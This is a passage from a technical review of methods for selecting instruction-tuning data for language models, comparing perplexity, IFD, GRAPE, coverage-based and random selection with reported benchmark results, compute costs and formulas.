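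The models agree much more on kinds of task. In the top 5% of Alpaca, requests to write a story appeared 119 times in LLaMA 2's selection and 117 times in GPT-2's. At the bottom, requests to rewrite a sentence appeared 140 times in LLaMA 2's ranking and 124 times in GPT-2's. This fits the earlier suspicion that IFD largely measures how open-ended a task is, which a very small model can detect. Li and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree because all these models trained on similar text and so learned the same broad structure of language.

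None of this requires the models to have learned the same facts. GPT-2 might assign a very low probability to the answer "Dodoma" even when a larger model has learned it thoroughly. If a developer scores data with GPT-2 and then trains LLaMA 2, a high score is weak evidence that the content is new to LLaMA 2. Any claim about how selection affects hallucination through unfamiliar facts therefore has to consider which model produced the scores.

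The target model's own choices also worked better than GPT-2's. On 218 test instructions, with GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA 2 7B trained on 5% of Alpaca chosen by GPT-2 had a winning score of 1.133 against the full-data model, where 1 means parity. Trained on the 5% it had chosen itself, it scored 1.303. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-2's selection lost to LLaMA 2's at every budget, with winning scores of 0.853, 0.761 and 0.927 at 5%, 10% and 15%. The examples on which the two models disagreed were therefore not equally useful for training. Results did not consistently improve or worsen with the size of the small scoring model. At 5%, GPT-2 XL's choices scored 1.064, below those of the smallest GPT-2.

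As in the 2023 experiments, the gain over the full dataset was larger where the training responses were weaker. The 13B model trained on the 5% of examples that GPT-2 selected scored 1.174 with Alpaca data and 1.041 with Alpaca-GPT-4 data. Three human judges preferred the 7B model trained on selected Alpaca data by 50 wins to 32, with 18 ties. For Alpaca-GPT-4, they split almost evenly, 49 to 46.

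### What selection costs

Developers usually report how little data they trained on, but they also have to pay for scoring everything they threw away. Yin and Rush put both costs under one budget:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

Here *D* is the full dataset, *S* the selected part and *K* the total computation available. The first term shrinks as the selection gets smaller, but the second doesn't.

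A common approximation shows how much this matters. Reading a token with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations, and training on it takes about 6*N*. Scoring the dataset once with the target model therefore costs a third of a full training epoch. If a scoring model has *n* parameters and the developer keeps a fraction *f* of the data for *E* epochs, the total cost, measured in full training epochs, is

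$$\frac{n}{3N} + fE$$

If the target model scores its own data and then trains on 5% of it for one epoch, scoring takes 0.33 of the compute needed to train on the full dataset for one epoch, and training takes 0.05, for a total of 0.38. With the same compute, a developer could train on a randomly chosen 38% of the data. IFD takes even more compute because it needs a second scoring pass without the instruction. When GPT-2 scores the data for a 7-billion-parameter model, however, even two passes take only about 1% of the compute of a full epoch, which is the main attraction of small scoring models.

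Yin and Rush tested the trade-off with more than 600 training runs on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their pool held about 270,000 examples, or 95.7 million tokens, from four instruction datasets, and each method had to find data for a particular target task. Besides perplexity, they tested:

- BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines;
- similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text;
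- LESS, which estimates from gradients how far each example would reduce the loss on the target task.

BM25 takes almost no compute, and computing the embeddings takes little. Scoring perplexity with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a third of the compute needed to train a model of that size for one epoch. LESS took 8.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, nearly twice the compute needed to train on the full dataset once.

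When only the amount of training data was fixed, LESS did best and perplexity came second. When the compute used for selection was also counted, BM25 and embeddings beat both LESS and perplexity for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, with a 7-billion-parameter model still scoring the data, the gains from perplexity and LESS justified their compute once the training set exceeded 5% of the tokens.

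To estimate the break-even point, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to the smaller models' results:

$$P = P_0 + (\bar{P} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda C / C_D}\right)$$

*P* is performance after using *C* compute for selection and training together, and *C<sub>D</sub>* is the compute needed to train on the full dataset. *P*<sub>0</sub> is performance before tuning, P̄ is the ceiling, and λ is how quickly a method's performance rises with compute. The training model was then made larger relative to the scoring model until the curve crossed the best results of the methods that need little compute. Perplexity selection became worthwhile when the training model was about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient selection at about 10 times.

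These ratios are rough guides. The 70-billion-parameter runs support the claim that compute-heavy methods are worthwhile at a ratio of 10, but no run tested a ratio of 5. The curve also assumes a single epoch and the same ceiling for every method. The study did not include IFD, whose break-even ratio should be higher than perplexity's because it needs an extra pass. Reusing scores also changes the comparison. In one 7-billion-parameter experiment on MMLU, LESS matched the best low-compute methods when its scoring compute was spread over 10 target tasks, and beat them at 20.

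Selection can cost much more in practice than the arithmetic suggests. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) priced it on a rented machine with eight graphics cards. IFD selection from Alpaca took 855 minutes and cost 111 dollars, while training on all of Alpaca took 120 minutes and cost about 16 dollars. For Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, selection cost 32 dollars and training on the full set cost 5 dollars. Much of the selection cost came from slow scoring, which took about 15 minutes per 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues reported 161 minutes for all of Alpaca, or about 3 minutes per 1,000 examples. Even so, a developer who selects data just to save money on one 7-billion-parameter model may spend more.

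When the pool is large, scoring it can take far more compute than training on the selected examples. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from 5.8 million. By the approximation above, one scoring pass over that pool takes nearly 100 times as much compute as training for two epochs on the selected examples.

### Random subsets of the same size

Beating the full dataset doesn't show that a score works, because a random subset may also beat it or come close. In the *Superfiltering* experiments, a random 5% of Alpaca had a winning score of 0.936 against the full dataset, compared with 1.133 for selection by GPT-2's IFD scores and 0.261 for selection by GPT-2's perplexity alone. On this dataset and with this judge, IFD selection therefore beat both random selection and the full dataset, while perplexity selection did much worse than either.

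Diddee and Ippolito tested whether such gains carry over to other settings. They trained LLaMA 7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, an 88,000-example subset of the FLAN collection of academic tasks, and a 196,000-example dataset built the same way as WizardLM. They compared random subsets with subsets chosen by IFD, longest response, ChatGPT's quality ratings, or DEITA, which combines a trained quality scorer with a check for near-duplicates.

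Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead narrowed as the number of selected examples grew. IFD's results varied widely. On Dolly, it was the best of the four methods with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a small trial would have led a developer to pick the wrong method for the larger run.

The ranking also depended on the test. Random selection came last on MMLU for every dataset, but it was competitive on average across a wider set of multiple-choice benchmarks. Success on AlpacaEval had little or no relation to success on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the more faithful of two answers, training on the full dataset beat every subset.

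One result favours the selection methods. Diddee and Ippolito built a second random baseline from the examples that none of the methods had chosen, and it did worse than everything else in most tests. The selected examples seem to contain something useful, but an ordinary random subset picks up enough of them by chance.

Ivison and colleagues worked at a scale closer to that of deployed models. Their pool contained all 5.8 million examples from the datasets behind Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model. About 70% of the examples came from a single source. They trained LLaMA 2 7B for two epochs and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, reading and chat. A balanced random subset draws equally from each source, while an unbalanced one is drawn from the whole pool regardless of source.

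| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

The two perplexity bands and IFD all did worse than both kinds of random selection in every column. Highest-perplexity and IFD selection got clearly worse with the larger pool, even though a good score should benefit from having more good examples to choose from. A likely reason is that they selected examples with more extreme scores, which tend to be odd or faulty. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the small pool but less than the top 0.2% of the large one.

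RDS+, the method that Ivison and colleagues recommend, represents each text by an average of the model's last-layer activations, weighted toward later tokens, and picks the examples closest to a few samples of the target task. Those samples give it information that perplexity, IFD and random selection lack. When the team instead used samples from an unrelated set of difficult user questions, the average score was still 50.4 with 326,000 examples, so access to the test tasks explains little of the lead. With computation taken into account, RDS+ began to beat random selection only at about that size.

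Shu and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with a newer model, the 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0, and its developers' pool of 2 million examples. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs and four benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, coding and reasoning. Training on the full pool gave a score of 83.25.

| Method | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
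| Middle perplexity | 81.87 | 82.49 |
| Longest responses | 74.24 | 74.53 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-W | 83.96 | 83.86 |

Training on a random 3.5% of the pool came within a point of training on all of it, which leaves any selection score little room to do better. The middle band fell slightly short of random selection, and RDS+ no longer had the clear advantage it had in the earlier study. Filtering probably helps less when developers have already balanced and cleaned the pool.

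CRDS-W, the only method with a consistent lead, modifies RDS+. Shu and colleagues found that they could reduce every number in the pool's vectors to its sign and still select equally good data, so they concluded that the vectors were highly redundant. CRDS-W removes the correlations between the vectors' dimensions and keeps 512 or 1,024 of the original 4,096 before it compares examples. The team reported the better of the two sizes, which slightly favors the method, but CRDS-W beat random selection by more than a point at both budgets.

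Su and colleagues also reported gains over random selection, using a score based on entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, whichever one the response contains. They tune the base model briefly on a random tenth of the pool and compute, for each example,

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{tuned}}$$

where each *H* is the average entropy over the tokens of the response. After removing the extreme changes in loss described above, they keep the examples with the lowest Δ*H*. These are the examples on which brief tuning makes the model least more certain, or even makes it less certain, as it did for about half of the mathematics problems.

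With 1,000 of 10,000 examples, this raised the mathematics average to 31.63, against 27.05 for the full pool and 27.04 for the lowest-perplexity band. On Alpaca, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.15% to 12.09%. Simply keeping the examples with the lowest entropy achieved more than half of each gain, reaching 29.80 in mathematics and 10.45% on AlpacaEval. However, the pools were small, and studies by Ivison and colleagues and by Diddee and Ippolito both found that results on small pools or budgets can fail to hold at larger ones.

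### Coverage

Pandia and colleagues offer an explanation for the strength of random selection. A random subset resembles the dataset it came from, whereas the hardest examples tend to come from a few regions of it. To measure this, the team turned each example into a vector with the target model, grouped the vectors into clusters, and compared the share of examples in each cluster before and after selection. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

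$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

*P* holds the cluster shares in the full dataset, *Q* holds those in the subset, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the shares are identical and 0.69 if no cluster appears in both. If a dataset falls evenly into two clusters and a filter selects examples from only one of them, the result is 0.22.

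Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of each of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday reasoning. They compared random selection with five difficulty scores, including high perplexity and pointwise V-usable information. The latter, which is closely related to instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares the probability of an answer under a model tuned with the questions and a model tuned without them. Random selection was competitive in every setting and often the best. Randomly selected subsets also diverged least from the full dataset in every setting.

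Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. This supports the explanation, but probably less strongly than the figures suggest. Larger subsets have both better coverage and higher accuracy, so some of the correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect on accuracy.

A more direct test is to select only for coverage. Pandia and colleagues grouped the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted, then drew one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection. They then applied the method to 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of instruction data, and trained OLMo 2 7B. The figures below are for BBH and for HumanEval, which tests writing short programs.

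| Method | BBH, 1% | BBH, 5% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 6.5 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 40.2 |

Training on the full 50,000 examples gave 48.5 and 45.9. The model trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity scored very poorly on both tests. Its MMLU accuracy was still 61.6%, slightly above that of the model trained on the random subset, so the training had probably harmed the way it answered rather than its knowledge. Training on 5% of the data avoided most of the damage.

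Coverage was the best method on MMLU from 5% upwards, beating random selection by up to 1.4 points. On HumanEval, it did worse than random selection at 5% but better from 10%. These differences are modest and don't show that coverage is always better. Difficulty added little once a subset was representative. When the team took the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster of the question sets, instead of a random one, accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell.

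The gaps that Shen and colleagues found in IFD's choices and the importance of variety in Han and Huang's method both suggest that selected data should be varied. Ivison and colleagues balanced their data by source, which adds variety without any scoring. With 326,000 examples, this improved on random selection by 3 points.

### Where the scores help

The averages hide one large and repeated success for IFD. The results of Ivison and colleagues with 326,000 examples look very different when separated by task:

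| Method | AlpacaEval (chat) | SQuAD (reading) | TyDi QA (multilingual reading) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 43.2 | 87.9 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 5.6 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| Middle perplexity | 20.7 | 86.2 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 45.7 |

IFD beat balanced random selection by 14 points on chat and even beat the mixture that people had assembled for Tülu 2, which scored 54.4. On SQuAD, where the model must copy a short answer from an article, it lost by 71 points. The sources of the selected data explain both results. IFD took mostly conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, while the perplexity filter favoured FLAN, whose academic tasks usually have very short answers. (One sentence in the paper's main text has these the other way round, but its breakdown of the selected data and the chat scores agree on this reading.)

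A model trained on long conversational answers tends to give them, and SQuAD's scoring penalises extra words even if the right answer is among them. Some of IFD's shortfall therefore comes from answer format. But IFD also trailed random selection on MMLU, and its average over the other six tasks was still 38.9, compared with 40.8 for balanced random selection.

The middle band had a smaller success on MMLU, where it scored highest of all the methods, 0.9 points above unbalanced random selection. This fits Yin and Rush's decision to use it for that test. Their perplexity filter was also worthwhile in this setting, where data is selected for one known task, provided that a small model did the scoring for a much larger one.

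Much of IFD's advantage in chat may come from longer answers. Ivison and colleagues used the original version of AlpacaEval, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its win rates may rise with answer length. Diddee and Ippolito used a version that corrects for length and found that IFD had no consistent lead over random subsets. But the correction doesn't remove every benefit of training on long responses. Su and colleagues also corrected for length, and in their experiments selecting the longest responses from Alpaca gave a win rate of 11.04%, higher than any of the three perplexity bands. In mathematics, selecting the longest responses scored 18.78, the lowest of any selection method they compared, while training on all the data scored 27.05.

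## Choosing the responses the model already finds likely

The filters in the previous sections start with one response per instruction and select which pairs to keep. Developers often have several responses to the same instruction, because public datasets reuse popular instructions and different models have answered them. They can then keep every instruction and choose among its responses. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) proposed GRAPE, a method that keeps the response to which the target model already assigns the highest probability.

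The argument for choosing likely responses is that pretraining gives a base model broad abilities, which a small fine-tuning set in an unfamiliar style can distort. Responses close to what the model would write itself should disturb those abilities less. The idea comes from reinforcement learning and preference training, where models often learn better from their own outputs than from those of other models.

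### How GRAPE scores a response

1. Collect several responses to each instruction, either from existing datasets or by sampling different models.
2. Run each response through the target model, before any tuning, and compute its probability given the instruction.
3. Keep the likeliest response, or the few likeliest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses in the usual way.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, ranks responses by plain conditional probability and mentions no correction for length. The published abstract of *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* refers to "normalized probability", and on their project page Zhang and colleagues specify that they normalise for length. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, likewise write the score as an average log-probability per token. For candidate responses *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>K</sub>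 to an instruction *x*, the normalised rule keeps

$$y^* = \arg\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{N_k}\log p(y_k \mid x) = \arg\min_{k}\ L(y_k \mid x)$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of tokens in response *k*. This is simply the response with the lowest perplexity.

Without the division by *N<sub>k</sub>*, every extra token lowers the score. For example, a 10-token response with an average loss of 1.0 per token has a total log-probability of −10, while a 100-token response with an average loss of 0.3 has −30. The unnormalised rule picks the short response, even though its tokens are much harder to predict on average. In a pool that mixes bare answers with worked solutions, it would mostly select bare answers and teach the model to leave out its working. The normalised rule picks the longer response in the example. It may even slightly favour longer responses in general, since their later tokens are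 often easy to predict from the earlier ones.

### Verified answers in UltraInteract

Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on UltraInteract, a dataset of about 80,800 problems in coding, mathematics and logic with more than 280,000 step-by-step responses. Six larger models wrote about ten times as many additional responses per problem, and the team removed those with invalid answers. The remaining candidates therefore differed mainly in how they reached and explained the answer.

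The team trained four base models on the GRAPE selection and on three alternatives: the original dataset, responses from Llama 3.1 405B alone (the strongest model in the pool), and responses drawn at random. The first two alternatives had as many responses per problem as the GRAPE selection, and the third used three times as many responses. Each figure below averages nine scores in coding and mathematics.

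| Target model | Original responses | Llama 3.1 405B responses | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE's largest leads, 13.8 points over the strongest model's responses and 17.3 over three times the data, both come from Qwen. For the other models, the leads were about 3 to 5 points and 4 to 10 points. Most of Qwen's advantage over training on the 405B responses was in mathematics. One likely reason is that the pool included responses from Qwen2.5 72B, a larger relative whose way of working through a problem the 7B model would find familiar. (Two of the nine scores behind Qwen's 45.1 are identical to those of Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error, so GRAPE's lead over the original responses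 may be overstated.)

Adding more correct responses did not help. Three of the four models did worse with the tripled data than with the original dataset, and Mistral did no better.

This comparison lacks a random baseline of the same size. The nearest substitute is a smaller test that trained Mistral on one response for each of about 80,000 problems. Mistral averaged 29.8 with the likeliest responses and 27.1 with random ones, but the team drew the random responses from the enlarged pool and the likeliest ones only from the original dataset. Both averages were below the 32.7 it reached with all 280,000 original responses, so having several responses per problem still helped.

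### Existing responses from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The second experiment used only existing responses. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are openly documented families of models whose developers reused many of the same instructions in supervised fine-tuning and in preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. Zhang and colleagues pooled the fine-tuning responses with the preferred responses from the preference data, which gave them 350,400 instructions with at least two different responses each, or about 1.03 million pairs.

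The baselines for GRAPE were a random response to each instruction, the least likely response, and S2L, which groups examples by how a small model's loss on them changes during training and samples equally from each group. The figures average six scores, two of them from AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest response (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
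| Random response | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least likely response | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| S2L | 350,400 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| All responses in the pool | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Pool plus the full Tülu 3 data | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

(The paper's results label the third row "Highest", but the list of baselines and the low scores both indicate that it is the lowest-probability control.)

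The first three rows are the best evidence for the method. They use the same instructions and number of pairs, and for every model the most likely responses gave the best result and the least likely gave the worst. The most likely responses beat random ones by 2.5 to 3.8 points. For Llama, the lead was 6.1 points on LeetCode, a set of interview-style programming problems, and 4.2 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 1.4 on the knowledge test MMLU. For Qwen, the lead on MMLU was 0.2. Choosing a different response to the same question seems to affect a model's problem solving and writing more than its knowledge.

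The proposed explanation, that familiar responses disturb the model less, has weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training. For Mistral, the distance was 8.006 with the most likely responses and 8.029 with the least likely. The difference was also below 1% for the other two models.

The GRAPE-trained Llama beat Tülu 3's own fine-tuned model by 3.5 points, using what the team describes as roughly a sixth of the training computation. That figure leaves out the computation for scoring. By the approximation in the previous section, one scoring pass over 1.03 million pairs takes about as much computation as training for one epoch on 343,000 pairs of the same length. Including the scoring pass roughly doubles GRAPE's total, to a little over a third of Tülu 3's. Generating new responses would add much more.

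In a further test on 575,000 instructions from OpenHermes 2.5 and related datasets, GRAPE raised scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by 1.2 to 1.7 points over randomly chosen responses. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring truthfulness, but it doesn't test what a model writes freely. The studies in this section measured accuracy, preference or forgetting. None measured calibration, but raising the probability of responses that are already likely may also make a model more confident.

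### Choosing instructions and choosing responses

Difficulty-based selection keeps responses that are hard to predict even with the instruction, and GRAPE keeps those that are easy to predict. The two look contradictory, but IFD compares examples with different instructions, while GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. An invented example shows how one pair can satisfy both methods:

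| Instruction | Response | Loss with instruction | Loss without instruction | IFD (ratio of losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling of a sentence | A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Correct the spelling of a sentence | B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Explain why the sky is blue | C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Explain why the sky is blue | D | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.82 |

GRAPE keeps A and C, the more likely response to each instruction. If a developer then ranks those two pairs by IFD, the top pair is C, a familiar response to a hard instruction.

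When examples with different instructions are compared, low loss often indicates a narrow task, so a filter that favours it can fill the training set with spelling corrections. When the responses all answer the same instruction, low loss instead indicates familiar wording or a familiar method. The two criteria still conflict somewhat, because replacing D with C slightly lowers the IFD score. A developer who wants to use both could choose the responses first and then rank the instructions, but the experiments above did not test this combination.

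The distinction also affects which facts the model is trained on. A filter on instructions can drop every question about Tanzania. GRAPE keeps a question about its capital, and if all the candidate responses name Dodoma, it only chooses the wording. But if one response names Dar es Salaam, as Alpaca's did, and the target model also assigns that answer a higher probability, GRAPE will tend to pick the false response. The answer check in UltraInteract guards against such errors. Zhang and colleagues applied no extra filter to the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 pool, so they relied on the quality of the existing data.

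### Perplexity across whole datasets

Low perplexity was also associated with better results in a study that compared entire datasets. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters and 10 English datasets, though they report mainly on 10 of the base models. In the central comparison, they trained each model on 1,000 random examples from one dataset and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

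The model tended to improve more after training on datasets with lower perplexity under the base model. The paper describes this correlation as clear in many tasks and models, but the main text gives no single coefficient. The average length of the examples correlated only modestly with improvement. Similarity of meaning between the training data and the benchmark was also a weaker predictor than perplexity, although mathematics data did help on mathematics and coding data on coding.

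This evidence is correlational, and for each model it comes from ten datasets that differ in many other ways. Three of the ten are parts of FLAN, and training on FLAN lowered most scores. If these three also had high perplexity, they could produce much of the correlation, even if their very short answers were what lowered the scores. The result may help a developer choose between datasets, but it doesn't show that the lowest-perplexity examples within a dataset are the best to keep.

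### Self-generated responses and forgetting

A model's own responses usually have very low perplexity under that model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) used such responses to further train instruction-tuned models. They had the model generate many responses to each problem, 32 in their example, and kept those that agreed with the reference solution. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the average perplexity under Llama 3 8B Instruct was 1.16 for the self-generated responses and 4.83 for the dataset's own solutions. On MATH, the averages were 1.34 and 2.45.

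The team then measured forgetting, the loss of ability on tasks outside the training data. They also trained on the dataset's own solutions while masking tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), so that these did not count towards the loss. This masked about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. The table shows relative changes in Llama's scores.

| Trained on | Responses | Change on that task | Average change on other tasks |
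|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dataset's own | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| MBPP | Self-generated | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| MBPP | Dataset's own, masked | +3.2% | −0.2% |
| MATH | Dataset's own | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| MATH | Self-generated | +9.6% | +0.3% |
| MATH | Dataset's own, masked | +6.4% | −0.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that high-perplexity tokens cause much of the forgetting, but their control experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When they trained the smaller Gemma 2 2B on MBPP without masking, scores on other tasks fell by 38.2%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the fall to 8.6%, and masking the lowest-perplexity quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Masking any quarter of the tokens therefore prevented most of the forgetting, and masking the high-perplexity ones prevented the rest.

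The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, also had a large effect. Without masking, reducing it from 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> shrank Llama's loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%. Masking still did somewhat better at the lower rate, with a gain of 1.4%.

Masking can keep a model from learning facts, a problem that wouldn't show up in tests of programming and mathematics. In the response "It is Dodoma", the name had a probability of 0.02 and would fall below the threshold, so the model would train on the rest of the response without learning the fact.

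Zhang and colleagues found that self-generated responses made results worse. They fine-tuned a base model, had it write solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Using these solutions instead of the original ones lowered the average score on the UltraInteract benchmarks from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral and from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. They blame the drop on a lack of variety in the solutions. The starting model probably matters too, because Wu and colleagues' models could already follow instructions and had abilities to preserve, whereas a base model has more to learn from better examples.

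### Long reasoning traces

GRAPE is less reliable for reasoning traces, the long worked solutions that recent models write before giving an answer. Developers often train a smaller model on traces from several larger models, called teachers. Just and colleagues tested GRAPE on mathematics traces that all reached the right answer and often exceeded 12,000 tokens.

Choosing the most likely responses worked well when they all came from a single teacher. The team divided responses from QwQ-32B into thirds by their average log-probability under the target model. Training on the most likely third gave an average accuracy of 38.2%, compared with 34.9% for the middle third and 32.0% for the least likely. The target model scored 35.3% before training, so only the most likely third improved it.

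The advantage largely disappeared when the team chose among traces from three teachers. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 41.2% accuracy when trained on the likeliest traces and 40.7% when trained on random ones. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 63.2% and 65.1%. Both models assigned the highest average probability to traces from Qwen3-32B, but training on that teacher's traces gave the lowest accuracy.

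Just and colleagues argue that a model learns individual reasoning steps and recombines them, while the average over a whole trace mostly rewards fluency. Their alternative divides the trace into *p* steps and scores each step *s<sub>i</sub>* using only the problem and the *k* steps before it:

$$\mathrm{LALP}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\log p\big(s_i^t \mid x,\, s_{i-k},\ldots,s_{i-1},\, s_i^{<t}\big)$$

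Here |*s<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of tokens in the step, and each step has the same weight regardless of length. Choosing the highest-scoring traces raised accuracy to 44.0% and 72.6% for the two models. Widening the window to half or more of the earlier steps brought back the misleading ranking of teachers, which supports the claim that distant context caused it. However, the method needs a separate scoring pass for every step.

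Developers still look for traces that a model finds likely. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) sets the goal of finding traces that are correct and also lie in the target model's high-probability region. But the likeliest traces may offer little to learn. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models on traces from 11 teachers, using 5,000 mathematics problems and three runs for each pairing. The results for Qwen2.5 7B with six of the teachers show the pattern:

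| Teacher | Average loss of its traces | Accuracy after training | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6% | 3.09 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3% | 3.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 52.0% | 2.89 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0% | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8% | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.36 | 42.7% | 3.83 |

The best results came from traces with a moderate loss. The last column shows the measure that Yang and colleagues propose instead, which divides the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their negative log-probabilities:

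$$\mathrm{RSR}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}(y_j)}{\sum_j -\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

The ratio divides a token's rank by its surprisal, which is the negative natural log of its probability. The model's most likely next token has rank 1, the second most likely has rank 2, and so on. A lower ratio is better. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 teaches the model almost nothing, and its individual ratio is 9.5. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 200 is far from what the model would produce, and its ratio is 29. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 3 has a ratio of only 1.3, because it is fairly unlikely but still among the model's top candidates. The absolute rank correlation between this measure and accuracy after training averaged 0.86 across the five target models.

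## What a high or low score says about the model's knowledge

The effect of data selection on hallucination and calibration depends partly on whether perplexity and IFD separate familiar facts from unfamiliar ones, though neither score was designed to measure what a model knows. They separate them fairly well among short answers in a format the model has learned, but much less reliably across a mixed instruction dataset, because a response can be improbable for reasons unrelated to facts.

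### Why a response has a high loss

A response can have a high loss for at least four reasons:

- The model doesn't know a fact in it.
- The model knows the content but would normally put it in a different style or format.
- Many other responses would be just as good, so each gets only a small probability.
- The response contains an error, and the model gives more probability to the correct version.

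Style affects perplexity whether or not the content is familiar. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), passages from language models had consistently lower perplexity than human ones across several datasets. If an instruction dataset mixes both kinds, a filter that keeps low-perplexity responses will probably favour the machine-written ones. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a few sample texts with a 13-billion-parameter model. A repetitive text and one with very simple words and sentences had the lowest perplexities, while a short, well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

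Where many wordings are acceptable, even a perfect model has a high loss. Let *q* be the distribution of the next token across all the responses people might write, and *p* the model's distribution. The expected loss on that token has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log p(y)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy *H*(*q*) measures the real variety among responses, which training can't reduce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from *q*, whether because of missing facts or unfamiliar style. Suppose a story could open with any of 100 equally likely words, and the model gives each a probability of 0.01. Its loss on that word is 4.6, all of it entropy. If the model gives 100 cities a probability of 0.01 each when asked for a country's capital, its loss on the right city is also 4.6, but all of it is divergence caused by a missing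 fact. A filter that scores only one response gets the same number in both cases.

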